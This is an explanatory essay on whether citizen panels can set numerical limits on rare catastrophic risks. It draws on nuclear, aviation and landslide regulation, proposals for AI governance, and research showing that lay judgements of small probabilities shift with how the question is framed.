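# Can Citizen Panels Set Numerical Limits on Rare Catastrophic Risks?

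## Numerical risk limits and citizen panels

A numerical risk limit is the highest probability of a stated harm, over a stated time or amount of activity, that an authority will allow. Regulators use such limits for aircraft, nuclear reactors, industrial plants and slopes that may slide onto houses. A citizen panel is a group of lay people who hear evidence on a public question, deliberate and report. Governments have consulted such panels on many subjects but have seldom asked one for a probability. Artificial intelligence (AI) gives a reason to ask whether a panel could supply one. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* found that government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable in nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines, while AI companies mostly govern themselves.

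An engineer who puts a dam's chance of failing next year at one in 20,000 is making an estimate, which better data could prove wrong. A regulator who allows no dam to exceed one in 10,000 is setting a limit, which data cannot prove wrong in the same way because it depends on how much danger people will accept for the water and power. In *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Hossein Nourbakhsh calls the setting of safety criteria a "predominantly social and political task". Experts who met at the 2025 AI Action Summit similarly agreed that thresholds involve value judgements, and that a precise probability can hide the extent of those judgements, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a summary of their discussion.

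### The parts of a limit

To turn a probability such as "one in a million" into a risk limit, someone has to specify the harm, the unit of time or activity, and the people exposed. Each of these choices can change how strict the limit is.

Landslides show the parts most plainly. In a guide for the Geological Survey of Canada, Porter and Morgenstern (2013), in *Landslide Risk Evaluation*, calculate the yearly risk as a product:

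R = P(slide) × P(reaches the person) × P(person is there) × V × E

V is the probability that the slide kills someone it hits, and E is the number of people at risk, which is 1 when calculating the risk to a single person. Suppose a slope fails once in 1,000 years, the debris has a 10 per cent chance of reaching a particular house, the resident is at home half the time, and a hit kills one time in five. The resident's risk is then 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in 100,000 per year. According to Porter and Morgenstern, this is the usual ceiling for new development in common-law countries, though authorities sometimes tolerate ten times as much risk for existing houses. If four people live in the house and keep the same hours, the expected number of deaths is four times as high, but each resident's risk is unchanged.

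The unit matters as much, because the same limit sounds different when stated per year and over a lifetime. If the limit on a fatal accident is one in 10,000 per year, a person exposed to that risk for 80 years has a probability of about 0.992 (0.9999^80) of escaping the accident. The chance of dying this way over those 80 years is therefore about 0.8 per cent, or one in 125. (Multiplying the annual risk by 80 gives nearly the same answer, but only when the risk is small. At one in 100 per year, it gives 80 per cent, when the true figure is about 55 per cent.)

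### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills one particular exposed person. Societal risk is the yearly probability of an event that kills at least a given number of people. Two identical chemical plants, one beside a farmhouse and one beside a town, may impose the same individual risk on each neighbour, but only the plant beside the town could kill a thousand people in one accident.

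Regulators set limits on societal risk with an F-N curve, a graph with the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill N or more people on the vertical axis. The limit is a line that falls as N grows. For more than ten deaths, the Dutch nuclear regulator limits the yearly frequency to one in a thousand divided by N squared. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) lists this limit among the criteria of some twenty countries and economies. Accidents that kill 100 or more people may therefore happen no more than once in ten million years, and those that kill 1,000 or more no more than once in a billion. Because N is squared, ten times the deaths requires a hundredfold lower frequency. This reflects a value judgement that one disaster with 1,000 victims is worse than 1,000 accidents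 with one victim each.

The example graph in Porter and Morgenstern has four regions. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. In the band between them, the developer must reduce the risk further if practicable. The fourth region, labeled "intense scrutiny", covers the rarest and worst catastrophes, those with very low frequencies and more than 1,000 deaths. The graph does not classify these risks as acceptable or unacceptable.

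### Tolerable, acceptable and ALARP

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace and industrial safety, built its system on the difference between accepting a risk and tolerating it. People accept a risk when they see no need to reduce it further, but tolerate it when they put up with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep working on it. The HSE first set out this approach for nuclear power stations in 1988, and by the time it published a revision in 1992, British regulators were increasingly applying the approach to other major industrial risks. The HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes an unacceptable region at one end of the scale, a broadly acceptable region at the other, and a region between them where a risk is tolerable only if it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. An operator satisfies ALARP by reducing the risk until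 the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained.

A British limit therefore often comes as a pair of numbers. For the risk that accidents at a nuclear site kill a person living nearby, the upper figure is one in 10,000 per year and the lower is one in a million. Gordon and colleagues note that below the lower figure the regulator generally does not spend its own resources seeking improvements. The Netherlands uses a single ceiling. For industrial hazards near new development, Porter and Morgenstern put the Dutch ceiling at one in a million and the British one at one in 100,000. They cite work by the risk analyst Ben Ale showing that the two regimes produce similar results in practice, because British operators must keep reducing the risk after they have met the limit. A panel asked to choose "the limit" would need to know which kind of number it was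 choosing. The surrounding rules can also change. Zhang (2026) reported in *NRC Affirms Science Behind Radiation Standards* that in July 2026 the NRC was planning to drop its requirement to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable", the American counterpart of ALARP.

Regulators usually choose the numbers by comparing them with risks people already face. Between 2000 and 2005, the average Canadian had about one chance in 175 of dying in a given year from any cause, one in 2,500 of dying in an accident and one in 10,000 of dying in a car crash. A landslide risk of one in 100,000 adds less than 0.2 per cent to this total risk, which Porter and Morgenstern consider low. They also warn against comparing landslide risk with dangers that people choose, such as smoking (one in 200) or canoeing (one in 500), because residents rarely see landslides as a voluntary risk.

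### Two limits and the people who set them

The best-known limit in aviation is one in a billion per flight hour. It applies to each "catastrophic failure condition" of a large aircraft, meaning a state, caused by one or more failures or errors, that would kill several people and usually destroy the aeroplane. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) publishes the figure as guidance, and its *System Design and Analysis* (2024) explains where the figure came from. When British regulators were certifying the supersonic airliner Concorde in the 1960s, they took the rate of severe accidents at the time to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that roughly a tenth of those accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a ceiling of one in ten million for all such causes together. Testing every hazard against a shared ceiling proved impractical, so they assumed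 that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the ceiling, which is one in a billion.

The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and has kept the values because the safety that aircraft achieve in service has been acceptable. The regulators derived the limit from an estimate of how dangerous flying already was and two round assumptions. Nobody in this history asked how many deaths passengers should accept. The limit applies to each condition separately. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, someone who flew 50 hours a year would have a five-in-a-million chance each year of being aboard when one occurred. That figure excludes sabotage and any probability for crew errors, which the FAA does not consider feasible to quantify. Besides meeting the limit, a manufacturer must show that no single failure can cause the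 catastrophe, and a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

The American nuclear goals have a more political history. In May 1979, weeks after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, the NRC's expert advisory committee urged it to consider numerical safety goals. The committee proposed a trial set in 1980, basing its limit for cancer deaths on a comparison with coal. It estimated that pollution from a coal-fired plant killed between 10 and 200 people for every ten billion kilowatt-hours, so it proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than 10 cancer deaths for the same output and aim for fewer than two. According to the NRC history, the commissioners adopted a different set on a trial basis in 1983 and issued the final policy in August 1986.

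The 1986 policy says that nuclear power should bring individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health", and that its risks to society should be comparable to or less than those of competing ways to generate electricity. It turns these goals into two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1 per cent of the cancer risk from all other causes. Gordon and colleagues express these limits as the usual yearly probabilities of five in ten million for prompt death and two in a million for fatal cancer. Those probabilities are 0.1 per cent of assumed yearly death rates of about one in 2,000 Americans for other accidents and one in 500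 for cancer.

The commissioners chose 0.1 per cent because they expected that at this level people near a plant "would have no special concern due to the plant's proximity". Many industry commenters had preferred 1 per cent. The NRC judges its regulations against these objectives, but the commissioners did not intend them to be the sole basis for licensing a plant. Gordon and colleagues found no such figures specified by the regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain or Sweden. The NRC's newer Part 53 licensing rule leaves part of the choice to industry, since applicants propose their own risk measures and objectives, as the law firm K&L Gates describes in *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

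Officials and engineers drafted these numbers, and outsiders commented on the drafts. Britain followed the same process. When the HSE consulted on its general framework, it received just over 150 responses, many of them consolidated replies from interested parties, according to its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. A citizen panel would involve lay people earlier, before a number was drafted.

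### Three kinds of citizen panel

The American political scientist Ned Crosby devised the citizens' jury, the smallest of the common formats, in the early 1970s. Organisers select 12 to 24 people at random, usually with quotas so that the group resembles the local population in traits such as age, sex and education. The jurors meet for several days, often four or five. They question witnesses who disagree with one another, then answer a question that the sponsor wrote beforehand, giving their reasons and often their votes.

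In a consensus conference, the lay members have more say over the question. The Danish Board of Technology, which advised Denmark's parliament, developed the format in the late 1980s from medical conferences at which doctors agreed on treatments. It recruited volunteers through advertisements or letters of invitation and picked about 15 for variety, so the panel was mixed but not a random sample. The members spent two weekends reading and deciding what to ask and which experts to call. They then questioned the experts in public over three or four days and wrote a joint report, aiming for wording they could all sign.

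A citizens' assembly is larger and slower. In 2004, the Canadian province of British Columbia chose 160 people by lottery, balanced by sex and electoral district, to consider how it should elect its legislature. Over most of a year, they studied the subject, held public hearings and then deliberated. They made a single recommendation, which the government had promised to put to a referendum. Later assemblies have often had around 100 members, met over several weekends, and produced a long list of proposals with the vote on each.

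Citizen panels differ from opinion polls because members learn about the subject and have to respond to one another before they decide. They nearly always deliver prose or a choice among options. A residents' panel in North Vancouver, which recommended numerical limits on landslide risk, is a rare exception. Elsewhere, someone would have to ask the panel directly for a number or derive one from what it wrote, and a group will nearly always produce a number if an organiser insists on one.

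### When a number means something

Three tests separate a limit that a panel has chosen from a figure that it has merely uttered.

A panel's number should be stable when the question is reworded. One death in 10,000 per year is about the same risk as a 0.8 per cent chance of death over 80 years, so a panel that accepts the first and rejects the second has contradicted itself. A regulator who used either answer would be enforcing the choice of whoever wrote the question. A shift due only to the wording or scale of a probability question is called a format effect. Some shifts are harmless. The FAA, for example, may treat a result within a factor of three as meeting its one in a billion standard. But a hundredfold shift would be as large as the gap between the British upper and lower figures for a person living near a nuclear site.

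The number should also follow from the panel's reasons. The American nuclear goals do fairly well here, because a reader can trace how "no significant additional risk" became 0.1 per cent of other risks and then five in ten million, and can see that choosing 0.1 per cent required a judgement. If a Canadian panel wrote that a new technology should endanger people no more than driving does, that would imply a limit of about one in 10,000 per year. If the panel then chose one in a billion, either the number or the reason would be wrong, and officials could not tell which.

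Finally, someone must be able to check whether the limit is met. Participants at the AI Action Summit said that thresholds are useful when compliance with them can be assessed. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* links this point to the capability thresholds in AI companies' policies, which state what a model can do without giving a probability of harm. Rare catastrophes happen too seldom for regulators to check a limit by counting accidents. To be 95 per cent confident from experience alone that reactors release large amounts of radioactivity less than once in a million reactor-years, a regulator would need about three million reactor-years without such a release, and the world has accumulated roughly 20,000. Aviation and nuclear regulators instead use models that calculate the probability of a disaster from the failure rates of parts, which engineers can observe. Where nobody can build such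 a model, an inspector might have no way to check a panel's limit, even if the number is stable and well reasoned.

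## The view that citizens should choose the limit

The argument for letting citizens choose a risk limit starts from the difference between a limit and an estimate. It has four steps:

1. Scientists and engineers can estimate how probable a harm is.
2. No measurement can tell them what probability is acceptable.
3. The answer depends on what people value, and on who benefits and who gets hurt.
4. The people exposed to the harm should therefore decide.

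Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, borrow a comparison from Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis. One accident disables a single person for a year and another disables 365 people for a day each, so both cause 365 days of disability. Someone who considers the first accident worse gives extra weight to harm concentrated on one person, and no further data about accidents could prove that weight wrong. The Dutch limit on nuclear disasters reflects a similar judgement in being extra strict about large accidents.

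It also matters who the victims are. In *Acceptable Risk*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (1994) imagines a regulator that lets a plant impose a one-in-a-million chance of death on someone who lives at its boundary for 70 years, or about one in 70 million per year. The same limit applies to a middle-aged worker who lives by the gate for the cheap housing and a child whose parents could not afford to move when the plant arrived. The probability is the same for both, so anyone who wants stricter protection for the child needs another reason.

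The last step of the argument needs more support than the others. Legislators and judges settle questions of value all the time, so it does not follow from the first three steps that citizens must settle this one. Fischhoff favored asking citizens because he thought other people are bad at guessing what citizens want. Risk professionals have little regular contact with the public and lead different lives, so they can easily report what they would want in the public's place, or what they would like the public to want. Fischhoff thought elected representatives and public interest advocates had similar limits as stand-ins. In *Risk and Rationality* (1991), the philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued on moral grounds that imposing a technological risk on people requires their free and informed consent. On her view, people would have a right to be asked even if an official could predict their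 answer perfectly.

### Fischhoff's citizen commissions

Fischhoff had been working on the problem since the 1970s, before the NRC adopted its nuclear safety goals. He, Lichtenstein and three colleagues wrote a report for the NRC, *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980). He then published a book with Lichtenstein and Slovic, *Acceptable Risk* (1981), whose first chapter is called "How safe is safe enough?" Khlaaf and Myers West ask the same question about AI.

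A court ruled in a case about vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) took the ruling to mean that the agency had to determine an acceptable risk for each type of source. The EPA surveyed the risks that Americans faced and the standards that other institutions used, and concluded that "No fixed level of risk could be identified as acceptable in all cases". Fischhoff thought that the court's opinion appeared to call for the standard that the general public would endorse, if anyone could collect its opinion and ensure it fully understood the consequences.

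His 1994 article proposes a way to find that standard. A technology would be acceptable if its benefits outweighed its risks for every member of society. This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which adds up everyone's gains and losses. Such an analysis can approve a project that makes a few people miserable if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, and many versions don't require the winners to actually compensate them.

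Fischhoff rejects the obvious way to apply his principle, which is to ask everyone affected whether they are satisfied. He writes that his proposal is "for the people" but cannot be "by the people", at least in such a fully democratic sense. There are too many technologies, and their effects are too complicated, for everyone to study them all. People with a veto over a particular plant would also have an incentive to demand more compensation than they thought adequate. And some people would refuse almost any risk, while others hardly care about their own safety.

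Fischhoff would instead recruit a random sample of citizens into "mock commissions or juries", which would work out general rules on behalf of everyone else for how much benefit people should receive for how much risk. Scientists would then estimate the risks and benefits of each technology, and analysts would check the estimates against the rules. He wanted the citizens to resolve all the political and ethical questions first, so that only technical work remained.

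Officials would still shape the result. A regulatory agency would tell the citizens which considerations the law allowed, and the citizens would decide how much weight to give each one. If something the law excluded mattered strongly to citizens, such as their dread of a technology, the agency might keep a second set of accounts that included it. Someone would also have to decide which attitudes to risk were too extreme to count. Fischhoff suggests excluding people who, for example, would risk malnutrition to avoid food with minimal traces of pesticide. Choosing whom to exclude is a value judgement, and an agency that excluded enough cautious people could turn a strict limit into a loose one.

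### The argument applied to AI

In an interview in autumn 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI and for people having agency. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replied that nobody had elected Altman to make that choice. Altman's statement weighs harm against benefit, as a risk limit does, but it doesn't specify how much harm is acceptable or at what probability.

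Austin believes the vast majority of people would refuse the trade if they had a say. The article cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be introduced. The poll is good evidence that people want rules but weaker evidence of how much risk they would accept under those rules, because a person can support regulation and still accept some danger.

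Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, object that technologists, mainly the companies but also AI safety organisations, are setting tolerances for AI without democratic deliberation. They rely on Starr's view that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. Starr saw technical experts going on to make the decision as a sign of an autocratic society. Their main concern is military AI, where they argue that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for weaker safety thresholds.

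Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, want the public involved for a different reason. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for the most advanced AI to develop at a more careful pace and promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) argue that this will not be enough to stop the race. They compare AI developers, and the American and Chinese governments, to the hunters in a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Together, the hunters can catch a stag and eat for days. Any one of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter would rather have the stag, but each will settle for a hare if he stops trusting the others to stay.

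On this account, each developer would accept a slowdown if it trusted its rivals to slow down too. Evaluators could report whether a company was keeping the agreed pace. But if the companies hire the evaluators and set the risk thresholds, the evaluators "cannot reassure a rival, let alone a rival government". Landemore and Tang conclude that developers need both verification and a witness whom every party believes. The essay's subtitle names a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of the AI companies and national governments.

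This is a good argument against letting companies set the thresholds, but a weaker one for letting citizens set them, since an inspectorate run jointly by rival governments might be just as reassuring. It also depends on the stag hunt being the right comparison. A government that would rather win the race than share a safe slowdown has a reason to keep going no matter how credible the witness is.

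### Stating the figure or authorising it

People who say that the public should decide how much risk to accept can mean two things. The strong claim is that citizens should set the numerical limit themselves. The weak claim is that citizens should authorise whoever sets it, for instance by electing a legislature that appoints a regulator. A country could satisfy the weak claim without convening a citizen panel.

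A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, comes close to the strong claim. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, divides AI governance into four tasks and considers which of them suit an assembly:

- **Stating values.** An assembly is "exceptionally well suited" to deciding what society values and how much risk it will bear for it. It can take its time, and it does not need to diagnose a technical fault.
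- **Diagnosing an incident.** This belongs to specialists, because it requires speed and expert knowledge. Sharing the details with an assembly could also spread dangerous information.
- **Responding to an emergency.** Officials should act, within bounds that an assembly helped to set beforehand.
- **Reviewing what institutions did.** An assembly can judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

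This division fits the distinction between limits and estimates well, since the assembly decides how much risk is tolerable and experts work out what is happening. But Xiyue does not ask the assembly to express the tolerable risk as a probability. The post's example of an assembly is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, which proposed policies to meet an existing long-term emissions target rather than choosing the target itself.

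Fischhoff also makes a version of the strong claim. He would have citizens state numerical rates of exchange between risk and benefit. They would not choose a single probability for all technologies, because he thought no reasonable society should want one.

Khlaaf and Myers West make the weak claim. They want governing and legislative bodies to make decisions about risk, and they say that the United States set its historical safety thresholds through broad deliberation among elected representatives, regulators and experts. One of their examples is a limit that Starr recommended for nuclear power, with an upper bound of about one death per 10,000 people per year. He chose it to match the everyday risks that people normally accept. Starr, an engineer, thought that a technologist's job ended with quantifying risk, but he also proposed this limit. That is consistent with the weak claim, because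 a democratic body could adopt or reject his number, but it would not satisfy anyone who wanted the public to choose the number.

Austin's demands are also closer to the weak claim. The article calls for AI governance that is at least representative, transparent and accountable, and a regulator answerable to an elected legislature might meet all three conditions. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes giving citizens more direct power. A randomly selected council would choose a small set of "constitutions", documents that specify the values an AI model should follow, and a company would have to adopt one to be eligible for federal contracts. The council would influence companies without stating any figure.

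Landemore's own proposals are mostly about a different kind of limit. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an essay that preceded the one with Tang, calls for a worldwide consultation about what people want AI to do and what it should never do. AI models would first gather and combine the views of a very large number of people. Participants would then deliberate online, and eventually local and national assemblies would feed into a global one. The result would be a set of principles that no court could enforce, with influence like that of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. None of the stages would produce a probability. Frazier and Landemore (2026) discussed the proposal on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Their theme was that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left "solely" to officials, experts and companies, which leaves room for experts to set the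 number.

Landemore and Tang's argument about evaluators is compatible with either claim. A threshold might reassure a rival whether an independent assembly wrote it or approved it after experts wrote it.

### From a value judgement to a number

Even if acceptable risk is a value judgement, a panel may not be able to express that judgement as a number. Those who want citizens to choose the numerical limit seldom defend the assumption that a panel can do this. Many firmly held values do not involve probability. For example, people may think that a company should never build a certain weapon, or that it should endanger only people who have agreed to the risk. A comparison such as "no more dangerous than driving" is easier to convert into a number.

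Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed research from psychology, sociology and political science and doubted that analysts could identify a socially acceptable threshold of risk. Fischhoff was more hopeful, though he warned that "the fact that we have questions need not mean that our informants have answers". He thought an ordinary survey would collect fragments of opinion and present them as deeply held values. The staff of his commissions would help members understand the issues and form stable views, and would try to balance the biases that such help introduces. This help makes it harder to tell whether a number reflects the citizens' views or the staff's. One check would be to run a second commission with different staff and see whether it reached a similar figure.

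Fischhoff's exchange rates illustrate the conversion. Suppose a commission of citizens decides that people should receive benefits worth at least $1,000 a year for accepting a yearly risk of death of one in 100,000, and that the required benefit should be proportional to the risk. Analysts could then calculate that a technology worth $500 a year to each person exposed may impose a yearly risk of at most one in 200,000. To apply this rule to AI, analysts would need a credible estimate of what AI is worth to each person. The commission would also have to decide whether the same rate applied to a disaster that might kill everyone, since nobody would survive to receive the benefits.

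A panel can sometimes give a range of limits instead of a single number because, as Fischhoff points out, a range of trade-offs can lead to the same regulatory decision. If members' preferred limits run from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 per year, a plant with an estimated risk of one in a million passes whichever limit the regulator uses. A plant at one in 30,000 passes under some members' limits and fails under others', so the regulator needs a narrower range to decide. For AI, where estimates of catastrophic risk can differ by factors of thousands, a wide range of acceptable limits would settle few cases.

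Officials also have to turn values into numbers. The NRC's commissioners chose 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent for their nuclear goals, and no measurement could have settled that choice. Officials know more about what engineers can achieve and what inspectors can check, but a panel could learn that from witnesses. The commissioners could not use their expertise to determine how safe people living near a reactor were entitled to be.

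## The view that very small probabilities defeat lay judgement

The main objection to letting citizens choose a limit is that lay people may be unable to express their judgement on the scale that regulators of rare catastrophes use. A person may know roughly how safe she wants to be but not know whether she means one in 100,000 or one in 10 million. Critics can agree that acceptable risk is a value judgement, but they argue that such small numbers mean little to most people, and even less to people who are afraid.

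### The case for specialists

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Probability Neglect* (2002) that when a possible harm arouses strong emotions, people think about how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Statistics could correct someone who overestimates the risk of flying because they remember a recent plane crash, but someone who neglects probability may know the correct figure and still refuse to fly.

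Sunstein thinks that elected politicians have strong incentives to respond to excessive fear, even by spending heavily to prevent harms that will almost certainly never happen. One of his examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. When the health department publicised studies that found little evidence of harm, the numbers seemed to make residents more afraid. Sunstein thinks Congress paid too little attention to the probability of any benefit when it later passed a law on abandoned waste sites. He proposes that legislatures delegate more decisions to officials who are partly insulated from public pressure, and that specialists review proposed laws. He cites *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), in which Stephen Breyer argues for giving technocrats a greater role in setting priorities among risks.

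Sunstein accepts that a democratic society will override specialists if its values justify doing so, and writes that "Democratic governments should respond to people's reflective values, not to their blunders". A citizen panel is meant to produce such reflective values, so his argument counts against panels only if the blunders persist after several days of evidence and discussion. He also allows that planning for the worst case is reasonable when nobody can assign a probability to it, and that spending a lot to prevent an unlikely catastrophe, such as a biological attack, may be worthwhile.

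Much of this case concerns estimates, which advocates of citizen-set limits would generally leave to specialists. But probability neglect would also affect the choice of a limit. If one in 100,000 and one in 10 million feel the same to a panel member, she has no reason to prefer one limit to the other, although the second is a hundred times stricter.

### Payments that barely follow the risk

Economists often test how people respond to small probabilities by asking what they would pay to reduce a risk. In standard theory, the payment should be nearly proportional to the reduction. Someone who would pay $50 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death should pay about $150 to avoid a chance three times as large. Fischhoff's plan for citizens to set rates of exchange between risk and benefit would need their answers to be similarly consistent.

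In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman gave people information about the likelihood of serious accidents at a chemical facility and studied what it would take for them to notice differences in that likelihood. According to Sunstein's account of the experiments, people would pay the same average insurance premium for risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in 10 million. The average premium was also about the same across risks of one in 650, one in 6,300 and one in 68,000.

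Each participant in those comparisons saw only one probability. People struggle to judge an unfamiliar quantity when they have nothing to compare it with, a problem the psychologist Christopher Hsee calls "evaluability". Most educated people would recognise one in 100,000 as worse than one in a million if they saw the two together. Panel members would see them together, so the experiment makes lay judgement look worse than it would be on a panel.

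However, people who see several probabilities at once also respond weakly. Michael Jones-Lee and colleagues found in a 1985 survey that over 40 per cent of respondents would pay the same amount despite a large difference in the risk of death. Ten years later, Jones-Lee's group found that people offered only 20 per cent more to reduce the risk of serious road injury by 12 in 100,000 than by 4 in 100,000. Other researchers found that the size of the risk made little difference to answers about illness from oysters and about pesticide residues on fruit and vegetables. In a study of hazardous waste, people offered less money for larger reductions in risk.

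None of these people had to pay. Real markets appear to respond better to small differences in risk, since riskier jobs tend to carry higher wages and car prices reflect differences in safety. But a market can do this even if most buyers ignore the differences, because a minority of attentive buyers can move the price. An attentive minority can't move a panel's vote in the same way, because the votes of inattentive members count as much as theirs.

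Kunreuther and colleagues concluded from the experiments that people can judge differences between low probabilities if they receive fairly rich information about the context, particularly if they see familiar dangers on the same scale. For example, an organiser could show a panel the yearly risk of dying in a car crash and ask how much safer a chemical plant should be. This is easier than choosing a number with no reference point, but the organiser can influence the answer by choosing the comparisons.

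### Fear and the line between safe and unsafe

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested whether emotion weakens people's response to probability. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of either a $20 penalty or a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For the cash penalty, the median payment rose from $1 at a 1 per cent chance to $18 at a 99 per cent chance. For the shock, it rose only from $7 to $10. The effect also held for pleasant outcomes. People preferred an emotionally flat prize to an exciting one when the prize was certain, but preferred the exciting one when the chance was low.

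A 1 per cent chance is enormous by the standards of aviation or nuclear safety, so Sunstein ran an experiment with smaller risks. He asked 83 law students at the University of Chicago how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. The seven options ranged from nothing to "$800 or more". Some students considered a risk of one in a million and others one in 100,000. In each group, some read a plain description of the cancer and others read that it was "very gruesome and intensely painful". With the plain description, the average payment rose from about $71 at the lower risk to $194 at the higher one. With the gruesome description, it rose from $133 to $241.

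The table compares the response in each of these experiments with the change in risk. If payments were proportional to risk, the last two columns would match.

| Experiment | Harm | Increase in risk | Increase in payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kunreuther and colleagues | Insured loss | 100 times | None |
| Jones-Lee and colleagues | Serious road injury | 3 times | 1.2 times |
| Sunstein, plain description | Cancer | 10 times | 2.7 times |
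| Sunstein, gruesome description | Cancer | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| Rottenstreich and Hsee | $20 penalty | 99 times | 18 times |
| Rottenstreich and Hsee | Electric shock | 99 times | 1.4 times |

(The Jones-Lee row compares reductions in risk.) Sunstein's students did respond to probability, to a statistically significant degree across both descriptions. The difference between the plain and gruesome versions was not significant, which is unsurprising with only about 20 students in each group. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people respond too little to small probabilities better than it supports the claim that fear makes the problem worse.

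Peter Sandman and colleagues found a stronger effect of emotion when they compared radiation from nuclear waste with radon, a radioactive gas that seeps naturally into houses. People told of identical risks saw the nuclear waste as a much greater threat. The extra outrage had almost as much effect as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. Comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect, but it still nearly matched that of a 2,000-fold difference. People responded in the same way to nuclear waste risks of one in 100,000 and one in a million.

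Some of this may reflect values instead of error. Companies put nuclear waste near people's homes, whereas radon occurs naturally, and a citizen could reasonably want a stricter limit for a danger that someone imposes. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) makes a related criticism of Sunstein's case for delegating decisions to experts, arguing that he overlooks how people's cultural outlooks shape the risks they fear. Values can justify treating waste and radon differently, but they do not explain why people would be indifferent to a tenfold change in the risk from the waste itself.

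People also tend to sort dangers into "safe" and "unsafe". They will pay more to reduce a risk from 1 per cent to zero than from 4 per cent to 3 per cent, although the reduction is the same. When offered insurance against an unlikely loss, many pay nothing and others pay far more than the expected loss. In one study, 90 per cent of people said they would not wear a seat belt when told that the chance of being killed was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per trip. But someone who makes two trips a day for 50 years has about a 0.9 per cent chance of dying this way. A panel that considered the risk per trip could therefore accept a limit that it would reject if it considered the risk over a lifetime.

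The mistake can therefore make a limit too lax as well as too strict. *High Stakes Decision Making* notes that many residents of places being considered for nuclear waste facilities dismiss the risk as negligible. One person may sensibly ignore a risk of one in 500,000, but if 200 million people face that risk, about 400 will suffer the harm. A panel setting a limit for a whole country would need to see the number of people expected to be harmed.

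### One sample, two formats

The largest known shift in the experiments discussed here comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. Between June and October 2022, it held a tournament on threats to human survival. According to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the tournament brought together subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, recruited online, to see how members of the public would answer the same questions.

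When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were 5 per cent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters (1 per cent and 0.38 per cent) and the experts (6 per cent and 3 per cent). In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, recalled wondering whether the institute had needed the superforecasters and experts at all.

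The institute then put a different version of the question to the same sample. It showed respondents ten examples of events and their probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". The median estimate for human extinction by 2100 was now 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI was 1 in 30 million.

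The first answer, 5%, is 750,000 times the second, 1 in 15 million. For AI, the factor is 600,000. If a regulator had set a limit of one in a million for human extinction by 2100, the estimate given as a percentage would be 50,000 times the limit, while the estimate in the other format would be one-fifteenth of it.

The institute changed two things at once, so the survey cannot show which caused the shift. The percentage format may have pushed answers up, because people who think an event very unlikely tend to write 1 or 2, and few would think of writing 0.0000067 per cent (about 1 in 15 million). The examples may have pushed answers down, either by teaching respondents how rare an event can be or by hinting at the kind of number the researchers expected. Researchers could separate these effects by dividing people into four groups and testing each format with and without the examples.

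In a further survey, the examples seemed to influence the answers. When the institute removed the rarest examples, several respondents chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was unsure whether they were bad at judging small probabilities or were trying to say that the risk was very low. If they meant "very low", they had a view about extinction but took the number from the researchers' list.

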